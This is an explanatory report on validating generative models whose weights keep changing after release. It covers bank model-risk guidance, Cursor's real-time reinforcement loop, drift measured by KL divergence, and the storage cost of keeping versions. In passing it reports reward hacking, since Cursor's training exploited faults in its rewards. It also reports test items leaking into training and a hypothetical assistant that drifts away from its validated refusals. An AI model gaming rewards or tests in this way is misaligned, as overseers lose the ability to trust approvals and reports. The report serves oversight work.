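# Validating generative models whose weights change in use: storage cost, undetected drift and hidden changes in behaviour

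## Why a model that keeps learning is hard to validate

Model validation is an independent check of whether a model is fit for its intended use. Banks validate the models behind their lending and risk decisions, and government institutes now do something similar with large language models. The validator examines the model in one particular state. In a neural network, that state consists of the weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and uses to compute its outputs. A checkpoint is a complete saved copy of the weights at one moment, and the validated version is the checkpoint that the validator examined and approved.

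Approval of a model carries over to later use only if its weights stay the same. A self-adapting model keeps training after release on data it encounters in use, and each round changes its weights slightly. A validator who approved such a model in January may find by June that the approved version no longer runs anywhere. How much that matters depends on how far the model's behaviour has changed since approval, which is hard to determine.

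### What validation certifies

The fullest written account of ordinary model validation comes from bank supervision. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance in place since 2011, with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). It describes validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, including how reliable it is and what its limits are. The work includes assessing conceptual soundness, for which the validator reviews the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and the developers' own tests. It also includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted loan defaults with actual ones. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent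 business need requires using the model sooner, the bank should limit its use or monitor it more closely until validation is finished.

After release, ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected given possible changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions", all of which lie outside the model. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) likewise concludes that under such guidance, monitoring looks for a model that has got worse because its surroundings changed, and assumes the model itself is fixed. The three difficulties used to organise the subject come from this paper.

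His reading needs one qualification, because SR 26-2 counts the "frequency and scope of model changes" among the things that determine how often to validate. The agencies therefore expect banks to change their models, but by adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment, which somebody at the bank decides on and can present for review. A model that routinely changes every few hours does not fit that description, and the guidance sets no threshold for how much change requires a new validation.

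SR 26-2 also does not cover generative AI. A footnote excludes generative and agentic models (those that act on a user's behalf over many steps) as "novel and rapidly evolving", and refers banks to their own risk management practices for suitable controls. Even for the models it does cover, the guidance is non-binding. Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announced that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. They had not yet done so by 9 July, the date of *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a review of the guidance by the consultancy CRA. SR 26-2 therefore contains no rule for a self-adapting chatbot, but it is useful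 as a description of the static lifecycle, in which people develop a model, validate it, and then monitor it in use.

Safety testing of large language models follows the same pattern. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. When a government institute tests a model and writes a report, the findings apply to the model that users will get only because the weights do not change between the test and the release.

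### How the weights change

Most self-adaptation is ordinary training that carries on after release. Nagaraj writes one step of it as:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient + noise

or, in symbols,

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηₜ ∇L(Wₜ, Bₜ) + ξₜ

Bₜ is the batch of data the model has just processed in use. The loss L measures how badly the model did on that batch, and its gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the step, and ξₜ stands for random noise in the training. For example, with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.500 would change to 0.498, ignoring noise. All the other weights are updated in the same way at the same time, and Nagaraj estimates that a contemporary language model has between a billion and a trillion weights.

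Each such step is tiny, but the batch, B in the formula, makes the model hard to validate. The batch comes from whoever is using the model, and the mix of users and requests can shift over time. Two copies of one validated version, installed at two firms and left to learn, would become different models that nobody could have examined in advance.

Many products seem to learn without changing their weights. A chatbot that recalls a user's name, or answers from an uploaded file, looks up stored text and gives it to the model along with the question. Meta's Muse Wonder models appear to have a feature of this kind. Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models for complex professional tasks* describes "Active Memory" as keeping relevant information from one conversation to the next, and the announcement doesn't mention changing weights. Stored text can still do harm, because it can alter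 a system's answers a great deal, but it is separate from the weights. A validator can therefore reproduce an answer by giving the stored text to the approved model, and someone can delete a document that causes trouble. According to the Oxford essay, there is no comparable remedy for a harmful pattern in the weights, because nobody knows how to remove one reliably.

The best-documented commercial example of a model that keeps learning is probably Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, is Cursor's own account of the training loop (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Software on the user's side records how people respond to the current checkpoint. Daily Dose of Data Science, a tutorial site that dates Cursor's account to March 2026, gives two examples of such responses: whether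 the user kept a suggested edit, and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. Cursor gathers billions of tokens, or word fragments, from these interactions and condenses them into rewards, which score the model's behaviour. A training step then adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor runs the resulting checkpoint through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if they show no significant regression.

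The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor's team can release several new versions in a day. Speed matters because training works best when the model learns from data it produced itself. Using data from an older version would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest, but they come from real work rather than a benchmark. The team also found that training had exploited faults in the rewards.

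At one release every five hours without a break, the loop would produce about 1,750 versions a year. That is a maximum, since Cursor claims only that it can ship "as often as" that. Jackson and colleagues explain that the test before each release is meant to catch an update that is worse than the previous version. A hundred updates can each pass such a test and still together move the model far from the version where the series began. The developers also run the test themselves. Under SR 26-2, that would count as model testing, which is part of development, whereas validation requires "effective challenge" by people independent enough to stay objective. The weights do stay fixed between releases, however, so a validator could, in principle, keep and examine each version.

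Composer's training data come from users. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a research system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the model generates its own training data. The system has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model receives a passage of text and produces a "self-edit", typically a list of things that follow from the passage. Fine-tuning on that list changes the weights through a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model is trained on the self-edits that led to better answers, so over time it produces more useful ones.

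Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 32.7% of questions correctly before any fine-tuning and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the bare passage. Self-edits raised the figure to 39.7% before the outer loop was applied and to 47.0% after two rounds of it, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with training text from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. Zweiger and colleagues then fed the system one passage after another and retested it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on those gradually declined, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. This matters for validation because an update meant to change one thing can unintentionally damage another. With SEAL, a log of everything users supplied would also not be enough to rebuild a given version, since the updates depend partly on text that the model generated along the way.

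SEAL is not ready to be a product. Every passage needs a ready-made set of questions, and testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. More recent research has dropped the training step. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues posted a preprint, which Faisal (2026) identifies in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* as *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers to maths problems and a programming workspace, and had it write changes to the weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Eight sessions produced three submitted edits and five withdrawals, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. According to The Rio Times, the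 gains did not accumulate because each session started from the original weights, although Faisal describes them as compounding. The newspaper had found no independent replication by 26 November. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model such a session produces.

### How common such models are

Most language models in use at the end of 2026 still seem to keep their weights fixed between releases. The Oxford essay said in January that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable general ones, and its author thought it was "pretty far" off by the standards of the field. In June *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, described the current generation as largely static because of catastrophic forgetting. It listed continual learning among the limits to governance that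 may emerge in years to come. In November the business magazine Inc. Russia, in a report on the start-up Noeri, still contrasted the company's planned systems with ordinary language models, whose parameters stay relatively unchanged after training.

The recent change has been in specialised models. Cursor's account, published two months after the Oxford essay, concerns a product with many paying users. If Cursor kept using the loop for later versions of Composer, the loop was also used on a model near the frontier. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Composer 2.5 as rivalling GPT-5.5 at coding for a lower price. It is unclear whether the loop still runs. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, and on 30 November the product became Grok Build. Neither Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) nor Cursor's *Grok 4.6*, a help page that listed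 Composer as still available, mentions the loop.

Other firms now sell the method as a service. Trajectory, a company of 18 people, lets customers connect an open model to their working applications, collect data on its performance and retrain it automatically on that data. Inc. Russia names the legal-software firm Harvey, Rogo, Decagon and Nvidia among its customers, and reports a $45 million funding round at a valuation of $300 million. Noeri has raised $110 million for systems that correct their own instructions and, where necessary, retrain individual models. Both companies insist that people stay in control, and at Noeri the customer's staff are to approve each proposed change. Funding rounds and customer lists are better evidence of interest than of use, and hard figures on how many deployed models work this way are lacking. Self-adaptation appears to be a minority practice, established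 in at least one big product and spreading among models for narrow professional tasks. A validator at a bank is more likely to meet it first in a contract-analysis tool than in a general chatbot.

### Measuring drift

Drift here means a change in the model's behaviour away from how the validated version behaved. Risk managers also use "model drift" for a separate problem, in which the validated version is still running but has lost accuracy because the world has changed.

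A model can drift without an attacker or a mistake. The Oxford essay gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that refuses certain security questions. Users object that they are professionals with a legitimate need, which is often true. If the model learns from what satisfies users, it will refuse a little less each week, and after some months the original finding on refusals will no longer be accurate.

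Nagaraj rejects comparing the weights before and after as a primary measure of drift. Some changes to the weights barely affect the outputs, while a small change in a sensitive direction can affect them greatly. For example, in an experiment from MIT's computer science laboratory, which The Rio Times recounts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, and that model's score on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

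The alternative is to compare what the versions do. For that the validator needs a reference set, a fixed collection of inputs on which to compare later versions with the validated one. In Nagaraj's scheme the firm and the validator choose it at the time of the original validation, record the validated version's output probabilities for every input, and each hold a copy. The quantity to compute is the behavioural divergence, which is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure from information theory, between two versions' output distributions on the reference set:

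D(old ‖ new) = Σ over inputs, Σ over answers: p_old × ln(p_old ⁄ p_new)

Suppose the set holds one question with two possible answers, "approve" and "decline". The old version gives "approve" with probability 90% and "decline" with 10%, while the new version gives them with 80% and 20%. "Approve" contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.1060, to the score, and "decline" contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.0693. The sum is about 0.037 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Two versions that give each answer with the same probability score zero.

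A validator setting a limit in nats should know that equal shifts in percentage points can give different values. A shift from 50/50 to 40/60 gives 0.020 nats, while one from 99/1 to 89/11 gives 0.081, because the measure is most sensitive where the old version was nearly certain. This is arguably desirable, since a validator will have relied on behaviour such as an almost automatic refusal. Direction also matters, since going from 80/20 to 90/10 gives 0.044 nats and the reverse gives 0.037. The formula adds up over inputs, so a thousand questions that each shift from 90/10 to 80/20 give about 37 nats, and a limit can be interpreted only if the size of the reference set is also given.

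It is easier to go wrong in choosing the baseline. Nagaraj computes the divergence between each version and the one just before it, and keeps a running total. If a model moves from 90/10 to 80/20 in ten updates of one percentage point each, the ten divergences sum to about 0.004 nats, but comparing the last version directly with the first gives 0.037, about nine times as much. If another model goes from 90/10 to 80/20 in one update and back in the next, its running total is 0.081, although it answers exactly as it did when it was approved. Nagaraj acknowledges this and calls the total a measure of activity, not displacement. The total is useful for tracking how much a model is being changed, but an approval applies to the validated version, so drift has to be judged by direct comparison with that version. The same arithmetic applies to Composer's release test and any other test that compares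 each version only with the previous one.

A reference set does not measure behaviour on inputs outside it. When a model learns from use, the test questions may also end up in its training data, so that it improves at the test and at little else. The Oxford essay raises this as an objection to continuous evaluation.

The validator's access to the model also affects what they can compute. A validator with weight access can read the weights and run the model themselves, so they can calculate the probabilities in the formula. A validator with output-only access can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights. They may receive only finished text, in which case they must estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Output-only access is common enough with purchased software, and SR 26-2 warns that banks may not get the underlying code,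 data or methodology from a vendor.

### The three difficulties

Nagaraj states the validator's problem in a single sentence with three parts, and attaches no figures to any of them.

He begins with storage, calling it "computationally infeasible" to keep or transmit the whole sequence of weights. If a customer disputes a decision from last March, someone has to establish which version made it, and they can't rerun the decision without that version's weights. "Infeasible" may be too strong, depending on the size of the model and on whether one saves the weights after every training step or only the versions that reached users. Composer's loop produces at most a few released versions a day, though each may take many training steps.

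According to Nagaraj, a validator without direct access to the weights cannot, in general, distinguish a model that has drifted significantly from one that has not. This seems to conflict with Nagaraj's own measure, behavioural divergence, which compares outputs. The two are compatible if the claim is about drift that does not show in outputs on the reference set. How much drift goes undetected is an empirical question that Nagaraj's claim does not settle.

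The last difficulty is that, according to Nagaraj, a model's behaviour can change dramatically in ways that simple performance metrics do not reflect. Most such metrics average a score over many inputs, and an average can stay the same while its parts move in opposite directions. If a coding assistant gains ten points on Python and loses ten on database queries, its overall score on a test with equal numbers of both does not change.

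## What it costs to keep every version

Nagaraj's claim about storage is the easiest of the three to check, because checking it only takes multiplication. The total depends on how many weights a model has, how many bytes each one takes, how often the firm saves a version and how many models it runs. For a single large model, the total varies by a factor of about 600 depending on what "every version" means, and the claim is wrong at the lower end of that range.

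### The size of one version

A computer can store weights in several number formats, and the shorter ones are less precise. FP32 takes four bytes per weight, BF16 takes two and FP8 takes one, so a model with 7 billion weights occupies 28 GB in FP32, 14 GB in BF16 and 7 GB in FP8. Firms that train language models by reinforcement learning mostly run them in BF16.

Training a model takes more room than running it. Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, keeps an FP32 copy of each weight and two running averages called moments, one of the weight's recent gradients and one of their squares. At four bytes each, these three numbers take 12 bytes per weight. As a rough check, *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts a training checkpoint of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, at 2.3 TB, or about 13 bytes per weight.

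To rerun a disputed decision, a validator needs only the weights the model was using when it made the decision, stored at two bytes each. Resuming training from that point to see how the model would have developed requires the full training state.

### A model released every five hours

Composer 2.5 has a reported 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. As an illustration, suppose a model of this size went through Composer's release loop at the maximum rate of one version every five hours, or 1,752 a year. Each version would take up 2.08 TB in BF16, and a year of them about 3.6 petabytes (1 petabyte, or PB, is 1,000 TB).

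The last column below shows what it would cost to keep one year's versions for another year, assuming that cloud archive storage (slow storage for rarely opened files) costs $1 per terabyte per month. This round figure leaves out charges for writing and retrieving files.

| What the firm saves | Size of each | Saved in a year | Cost of holding it for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights, every release | 2.08 TB | 3.6 PB | $44,000 |
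| Full training state, every release | 12.48 TB | 22 PB | $262,000 |
| BF16 weights, every training step | 2.08 TB | 364 PB | $4.4 million |
| Full training state, every training step | 12.48 TB | 2,190 PB | $26 million |

The last two rows assume 100 training steps per release. Cursor doesn't disclose the real number. Jackson and colleagues explain that user feedback is noisy and that the loop needs large batches of it to make progress, so the real number may well be lower.

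In April SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, so $44,000 a year would be a small expense for Cursor. After five years of releases, the archive would hold 18 PB and cost $219,000 a year. The assumed storage price could be much too low, but even at twenty times that price, holding one year of releases would cost about $875,000 a year.

A validator has less reason to want the version from every training step. No user relied on the versions between releases, so there are no decisions from them to dispute. Those versions would help someone find when a behaviour appeared, but that is more a research question than a condition of approval.

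Nagaraj's claim also covers transmitting the weights, which leaves less margin. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a checkpoint with a trillion weights takes 87.5 minutes to travel between two of Amazon's data-centre regions. A firm could send one every five hours but not after every training step, because 100 steps in five hours leaves three minutes for each. A validator with an ordinary connection of 400 megabits per second would need 11.6 hours to receive each release, and so would fall further and further behind. The validator would have to work inside the provider's data centre or receive something smaller than a full copy.

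### Why most stored weights stay the same

Engineers have already worked on making the copies smaller, for reasons unrelated to validation. In large-scale reinforcement learning, one group of machines often updates the weights while another runs the model to produce new answers for training. The second group needs fresh weights every step or every few steps, and sending full copies over long distances is too slow. In BF16, however, consecutive versions are nearly identical.

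The cause is rounding. BF16 has seven bits for the digits of a number, so it can represent only 128 values between one power of two and the next. The gaps between these values grow with the size of the number, from about 0.0078 between 1 and 2 to 0.0625 between 8 and 16. After each update, the computer rounds the weight to the nearest of these values, so the weight changes only if the update is more than half a gap, which is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size. As a rule of thumb, a BF16 weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its size.

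A single update in reinforcement learning is usually much too small to change a weight stored in BF16. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used a learning rate of 0.000003. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, so its updates stay close to the learning rate however large the gradients are. A typical weight in the models they studied is around 0.01, and 1/256 of that is about 0.00004, so it would take about 13 updates in the same direction to change the stored value. The FP32 copy adds up the small updates until the total is large enough to show in BF16.

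This also explains how Cursor can say its loop adjusts all the weights. Each step changes almost every weight in the FP32 copy, but would change only about one in a hundred in a BF16 copy.

### How a sparse patch works

A sparse patch records the position and new value of each weight whose stored value changed between two versions. PULSE, Miahi and Belilovsky's system, finds these weights by comparing the old and new BF16 checkpoints bit by bit. It sorts the positions and replaces each with its distance from the previous one, because small numbers take up fewer bytes. A general-purpose compression program then shrinks the result. To rebuild the new version, the receiving machine decompresses the patch, turns the distances back into positions and writes the new values over the old ones.

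Overwriting old values with new ones involves no arithmetic, so the rebuilt version matches the original in every bit. A validator needs that exact match to treat the rebuilt model as the one that was running in March. If each patch instead stored the difference between the old and new values, the computer would round when adding it back, and the errors could build up over a long chain of patches.

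Jiang and colleagues found a more compact method that is also exact. For most weights, they record which bits flipped. If the last two bits of a weight go from 01 to 10, both have flipped, so the record is 11. Using these records wherever possible made patches for one model 38–40% smaller than overwriting alone. Applying a record a second time restores the old value, so an archive of only these records could be read backwards from the current version as well as forwards from an old one. But a machine that applies a patch twice by mistake undoes it, whereas overwriting twice does no harm.

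### How much space patches save

Miahi and Belilovsky measured five models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights over 400 steps of training on maths problems. On average, about 99% of the BF16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, and the share was above 98% at every step. They also ran PULSE over the public internet with two models of 7 billion weights. The patches averaged 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than a full copy of 14 GB. Every rebuilt version passed a checksum test, which compares a short fingerprint of the rebuilt weights with one of the originals.

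The pattern also holds for much larger models than these. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights in five reinforcement-learning set-ups, and between 0.60% and 0.70% of its BF16 weights changed per step. They compared formats in one of these set-ups, and only 0.07% of the weights changed in FP8, which rounds more coarsely. The changes were spread thinly across the model, with only 5–6% of its weight tables unchanged, so a firm could not get the same saving by skipping whole parts of the model.

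Each changed weight costs more to record than an unchanged one, because the patch must give its position. Without compression, Hu and colleagues need four bytes for the position and two for the value, or six bytes where a full copy needs two. The saving is therefore:

size of full copy ⁄ size of patch = 2 ⁄ (6 × share changed) = 1 ⁄ (3 × share changed)

If 0.62% of the weights change, the patch is about 54 times smaller than the full copy. Compression reduces the patch to around 3.2 bytes per changed weight, making it about 100 times smaller than the full copy. Hu and colleagues put the reduction after compression at 60 to 101 times across four models with 8 to 671 billion weights. However, their speed tests used uncompressed patches, so the compressed figures are better evidence of patch size than of how a finished system would perform.

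Jiang and colleagues measured six other models and found that 0.6–1.2% of weights changed per step. Other teams they cite reported up to 2%. The share seems to vary with the model and the training recipe, but the savings should be of a similar order in all these cases.

In the illustration above, a patch for one training step would take 21 to 35 GB, and a year of patches would take 3.6 to 6.1 PB. Adding a full copy at each release brings the total to between 7 and 10 PB. At the assumed price, storing this record of every training step would cost roughly $87,000 to $117,000 a year, compared with $4.4 million for full copies.

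Cursor already produces patches like these. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the machines training Composer 2 uploaded only the differences after every step to shared storage, and clusters in the US and Europe rebuilt the weights from that chain of differences. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same open checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and reportedly followed the same training recipe. The report is about the main training run, and it is unclear whether the loop that learns from users works the same way. If it does, a step-by-step history of the model exists at some point on storage Cursor rents, and the company would mostly just have to avoid deleting it.

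Systems built for training delete older versions. By default, PULSE keeps the 100 most recent patches and the 10 most recent full copies, plus any older full copy that those patches depend on. In the internet test, which uploaded a patch about every six minutes, 100 patches would cover about ten hours.

### What patches cannot do

The savings shrink as more steps separate two versions, because more weights cross a rounding boundary. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, over 98% of weights were unchanged after 8 steps and over 97% after 32. Earlier research they cite found that 5–30% of weights had changed by the end of reinforcement learning. The share of changed weights grows more slowly than the number of steps, partly because the same weights keep changing. By the tenth step in one of Hu and colleagues' runs, roughly three-quarters of the weights that changed had also changed at an earlier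 step.

Two releases 100 steps apart might therefore differ in anything from 3% to 30% of their weights. Peng and colleagues use one bit per weight to mark whether it changed and then list the new values in order, which takes 1/8 byte for every weight plus two bytes for each that changed. This method takes less space than an uncompressed list of positions once more than about 3% of weights have changed. With it, a patch between releases would be about 11 times smaller than a full copy if 3% had changed and not quite 3 times smaller if 30% had. Peng and colleagues report a 16-fold saving for weights, which is the most their method can achieve because the marks alone take up a sixteenth of a BF16 checkpoint.

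Other kinds of training change more weights at once. Peng and colleagues found that 15% of weights differed between two consecutive steps in the training of GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, which would reduce storage nearly fivefold. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text, typically uses higher learning rates than reinforcement learning. A system like SEAL, which fine-tunes on text it has written itself, might therefore produce larger patches than Composer if it updated all its weights. Miahi and Belilovsky also warn that their explanation for the sparsity depends on the Adam optimiser, and that newer optimisers such as Muon may not produce the same sparsity.

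A patch works only on the version it was made from, so rebuilding a version means starting from a full copy and applying each patch in order up to that version. If one patch is missing or damaged, every version from that patch until the next full copy is lost. More frequent full copies reduce this risk but use up much of the space saved. Miahi and Belilovsky made one full copy for every 50 patches. At that rate, 1,000 versions of a 7-billion-weight model take up 388 GB, with 280 GB in full copies and 108 GB in patches. Storing each version in full would take 14,000 GB, which is 36 times as much, or 130 times as much as the patches alone. Rebuilding is fairly quick, at least for a model this small. On a 400-megabit connection, the full copy downloads in under five minutes and each patch takes about four seconds to download, apply and check, so even the last version before the next full copy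 is ready in about eight minutes.

The more serious limitation is that sparse patches do not restore the full training state. They rebuild the BF16 model that people used, so a validator can test it and compare it with the validated version. But they omit Adam's two moments and the small updates that had built up in the FP32 copy, so resuming training from a rebuilt version would probably produce a different next version from the original. Hu and colleagues found that over 99.4% of the FP32 weights changed at every step, so storing those weights as sparse patches would save almost no space.

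### Compressing whole checkpoints

For the training state, a firm has to use general compression, which saves much less. Waddington and Constantinescu (2024), in *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots*, studied over 28 TiB of published checkpoints from six language models, three in BF16 and three in FP32. They found that the leading bits of a weight, which hold its sign and rough size, rarely change between checkpoints, while the last few bits change almost at random. Their program separates the stable bytes from the unstable ones and uses short codes for the most common bytes, which reduced the data to about 60% of its original size. The changes between checkpoints of the BLOOM model became more compressible as its training settled, and for some sets of weights the compressed size fell from about 40% of the original to below 10%.

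If the entire training state in the illustration shrank to 60% of its size, saving it at every release would take about 13 PB a year instead of 22 PB. At the speed Waddington and Constantinescu measured on 16 processor cores, compressing the 12.48 TB state would take about 70 minutes, well within the five hours between releases.

Some methods save more space by giving up exactness, which makes them unsuitable as evidence of what a past version did. Peng and colleagues halve the size of Adam's moments by rounding them to one byte each. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the total size of checkpoints by a factor of up to 22.6 by saving each layer of the model only after it has changed noticeably. After a crash, the system assembles a model from the latest saved copy of each layer, and these copies may come from different steps. This is good enough to continue training, because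 the loss afterwards stayed within 0.54% of what it would have been without the crash. But the assembled model may never have existed before, so a validator who tested it might be testing a model no customer had used.

### One adapter per user

A service might also adapt to each user separately. The cheap way to do this is to keep one large model fixed and train a small adapter for each user. Suppose a service has a million users, each adapter takes up 50 MB, and the firm saves every adapter daily. This adds up to 50 TB a day, or 18 PB a year, five times as much as the releases of the trillion-weight model. At the assumed price, storing a year's adapters would cost $219,000, or 22 cents per user.

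Sparse patches would hardly reduce this, because nearly every weight in an adapter changes at each step, which is why Hu and colleagues' system copies adapters whole. But the firm needs to keep only one copy of the large model. If every user had their own copy of a trillion-weight model and the firm saved each one daily, the archive would grow by 759 million TB a year, and storing one year's growth would cost about $9 billion. Storage would then be infeasible, but so would the service itself, because the firm would have to keep a million copies of the model ready to run before it archived any of them.

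### When storage becomes too expensive

Whether a bill is too high depends on who pays it, but a fixed budget gives some idea of the scale. At $1 per terabyte per month, $1 million a year pays for holding about 83 PB. That is enough for a year of any one of the following:

- full BF16 copies of one trillion-weight model, saved every 13 minutes
- every release of 22 such models, each updated every five hours
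- every release of about 3,400 models with 7 billion weights each, updated at the same rate
- daily adapters for about 4.5 million users

A firm with one self-adapting model, or a few dozen smaller ones for narrow professional tasks, can clearly keep every version it serves to users. If it stores them as sparse patches, it can probably keep every training step too, as long as it trains by reinforcement learning in BF16 and does not need the training state.

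Nagaraj's claim becomes more plausible for a vendor that runs a separate large model for each customer. With a thousand customers, each with a trillion-weight model updated every five hours, keeping a year of full copies would cost $44 million. Storing patches between releases might cut that to between $4 million and $16 million. Even full copies would cost only $44,000 per customer, which is probably small compared with the cost of running a model that size for a year. The claim is strongest for storing the full training state at every step. Sparse patches don't work for that state, and storing it would cost $26 million a year for a single model, or perhaps $16 million with general compression. A firm that wanted to be able to resume training from any past point would do better to keep a replay log and recompute the state when needed.

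## Records that do not contain the weights

A replay log records the training data, their order, the settings and the random seeds. With the log and a saved earlier copy of the model, a firm can repeat the training and rebuild a version it never kept. A hash chain is far smaller, because it holds only a short fingerprint of each version. A validator can use the fingerprint to check whether a given model is the one that was running on a certain day. An event-triggered log holds a few measurements, which the firm's software records whenever the model's behaviour changes by a set amount. It shows how much the model changed, and when.

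If a customer disputes a decision from last March, the firm can use a replay log to recover the March model, and the validator can use a hash to confirm that it is the right one. Neither record helps the validator much in deciding whether January's approval still holds. That requires measurements of the relevant behaviour.

### What a replay log contains

Cursor's loop learns from billions of tokens per release. If a release uses five billion tokens at four bytes each, it adds 20 GB to the log, about a hundredth of the 2.08 TB that a trillion-weight model takes up in BF16. A year of releases at the maximum rate adds 35 TB, which costs about $420 a year to store at the same price as before.

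The tokens alone are not enough to repeat the training. The firm also needs:

- a full training state to start from, including Adam's moments, because these affect every later update
- the order of the examples and their grouping into batches
- the rewards, and any text that the model generated for its own training (as SEAL does)
- the learning rate and random seed for each update
- the exact code, software versions and type of hardware

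Apart from the starting state, all of this takes little storage. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that writes 32 bytes for each small batch of examples. Eight bytes hold the random seed, four hold the learning rate and four hold the update number. The rest hold the batch length, a marker for the end of an update, and codes for detecting errors. A separate file lists the examples in order.

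A replay log is more expensive than it looks because it needs a saved starting state, which takes up 12.48 TB for the trillion-weight model. If the firm saves one a week, storing a year's worth costs about $7,800. Rebuilding a version then means repeating up to a week of training, with about 17 releases to repeat on average, and takes roughly as much computing as the original updates did.

As a rough estimate, suppose that each token passes through 32 billion of the model's weights, since many large models use only some of their weights at a time. Suppose also that a GPU (the type of chip that trains most language models) does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At the usual six operations per weight per token, one release takes about 670 GPU-hours, or $1,300, and the average rerun costs about $23,000. Keeping every release in BF16 would cost $44,000 a year,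 so replay saves no money for a firm that expects more than one or two such disputes a year. The log is worth much more to someone who wants the full training state at any step, because that state is far more expensive to store.

### Why a rerun may produce different weights

Even with a complete log, a rerun can end at different weights, because computers round and the rounded result can depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps two significant digits would round 10 + 0.4 to 10, and adding another 0.4 would give 10 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, then 10.8, which rounds to 11. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

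Training consists largely of long sums. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split it differently. The order of addition can also vary between two runs on the same machine. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the cause is often instructions that add each number to the total as soon as it arrives. *DASH* (2026) reports run-to-run differences of around 0.0001 in the gradients computed by ordinary programs for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others.

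Differences can also come from rounding, random number generation and the order of the data. Some chips compute a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. The same random seed produces different numbers on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU and a CPU. In many training programs, changing the number of machines also changes the order of the data.

These differences start in the last digits and grow because each update builds on the last. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and data order. Repeat runs on the same type of GPU gave identical results, but the weights from different types increasingly diverged. They warn that two such models can have similar average accuracy and still make very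 different individual predictions. A validator investigating one disputed decision therefore cannot rely on a rerun on a different type of GPU, since it may produce the opposite decision.

### Making training repeatable

Srivastava and colleagues designed a scheme for a client to hire an auditor to check a company that trains models for others. The trainer computes in higher precision than the model needs and rounds after each layer, which removes most of the differences between GPUs' results. A few values fall so close to a rounding boundary that different GPUs round them in opposite directions. The trainer therefore logs its rounding decisions, and the auditor copies them where its own rounding might differ.

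This method reproduced training exactly across all three GPU types, for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log took up 18 to 20 MB per step for GPT-2, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged decisions. A sparse patch for a model of that size would take roughly 2 to 4 MB if reinforcement learning changed as few weights as in the larger models. Saving the changed weights could therefore take less space than saving what another GPU needs to recompute them.

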